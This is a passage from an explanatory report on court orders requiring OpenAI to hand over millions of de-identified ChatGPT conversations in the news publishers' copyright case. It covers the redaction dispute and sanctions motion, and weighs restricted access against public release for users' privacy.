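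District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he accepted that three safeguards together were enough: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls. Stein distinguished that case partly because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, a phrase quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. He also found no rule that required Wang to choose the least intrusive option.

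Reducing the sample size makes it less likely that Maria's conversation is included, but doesn't protect her if it is. De-identification protects her from a casual reader, and the protective order protects her from a lawyer who might want to look her up. Both judges had to decide only whether handing over the conversations was proportionate, not whether the conversations were anonymous.

Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and that Wang put too much faith in anonymisation. It wrote of 20 million users, but the order covered 20 million conversations, and some users probably wrote several. The privacy argument for OpenAI's search proposal is strong, since it would have exposed perhaps a thousand conversations. But OpenAI would have controlled the search for evidence against itself, and the other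 side couldn't have checked what the search missed.

### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its objection was still pending. According to a later motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), an AI tool to which OpenAI had added extra layers had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing, Wang put the number of conversations at 15.4 million, which means over 1,200 redactions per conversation. She called the data "unusable" and, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026), told the company to redo the work and redact less. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

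MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports that the news organisations also complained that OpenAI had removed links to their websites and articles. A cautious tool removes links because they can identify users, but in this case the links were evidence. Surrogates could have been worse, because if a program had changed the names in a copied article, a search for the original wording would have missed those sentences, with no blank to show why. A program for such a case would have to leave the names of public figures and the web addresses of news sites unchanged, and someone would have to check a sample before delivery.

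### The further 88 million

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. In the order, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Wang told the parties to agree on a protocol to de-identify the conversations and protect users' privacy, in light of her earlier rulings on the 20 million conversations. The parties were to discuss the details in a confidential conference, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026).

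Together the two orders cover 108 million conversations. The court had counted the reduction to 20 million as one reason users were safe, but four months after the first order the total was more than five times as large. Users' safety now depends more on the other two safeguards.

On 9 July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding its ability to search the conversations and deleting billions of them. They allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and 731,402 more because of a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample as evidence. OpenAI replied on 14 August that the motion misrepresents routine steps in a hard-fought case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). As of 2 November, the court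 had not yet ruled on whether the case can be decided without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### Restricted access and open publication

The lawyers in the copyright case have text that would be unsafe to publish. According to OpenAI, as reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Ars Technica, January 2026), they can search the conversations but can't copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant. The court could punish a lawyer who looked up Maria and told her employer about her, but an anonymous stranger who did the same with a public dataset would probably never be taken to court.

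Restricted access removes the means of identification. If a researcher reads Maria's message on a computer that has no web access and allows no copying, an agent can't compare it with the breeders' directory. The researcher could still remember the sheepdog and search for it at home, so the custodian also needs a contract and a record of who read what. OpenAI went further for its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*. It de-identified about a million messages and had programs sort them, without letting any member of the research team read them.

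These controls weaken as more people get access. In December 2025 Wang extended the order so that the authors suing OpenAI would also receive the 20 million conversations. If ten organisations each hold a copy and each has a 1 percent chance of a breach per year, the chance of at least one breach is almost 10 percent per year. Keeping a single copy and having people use it where it is stored avoids most of this added risk.

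A publisher can attach conditions to a public download too. The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids attempts to identify people in the data and lets the publishers require users to delete their copies. Honest researchers will comply, but the publishers can't check whether others do, and the conditions don't bind a person who gets the files from somebody else. AOL took its search logs offline within days in 2006, but others had already copied them, and researchers were still running new attacks on them twenty years later.

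Under HIPAA, some experts certify a dataset as de-identified only for a limited period, because new technology and new public information can raise the risk of re-identification. If a certificate for Maria's conversation expires after two years, the custodian of a closed system can withdraw access until somebody has tested the data against current models. A publisher that has posted the conversation online can remove its own copy, but other people can keep using the copies they have downloaded.
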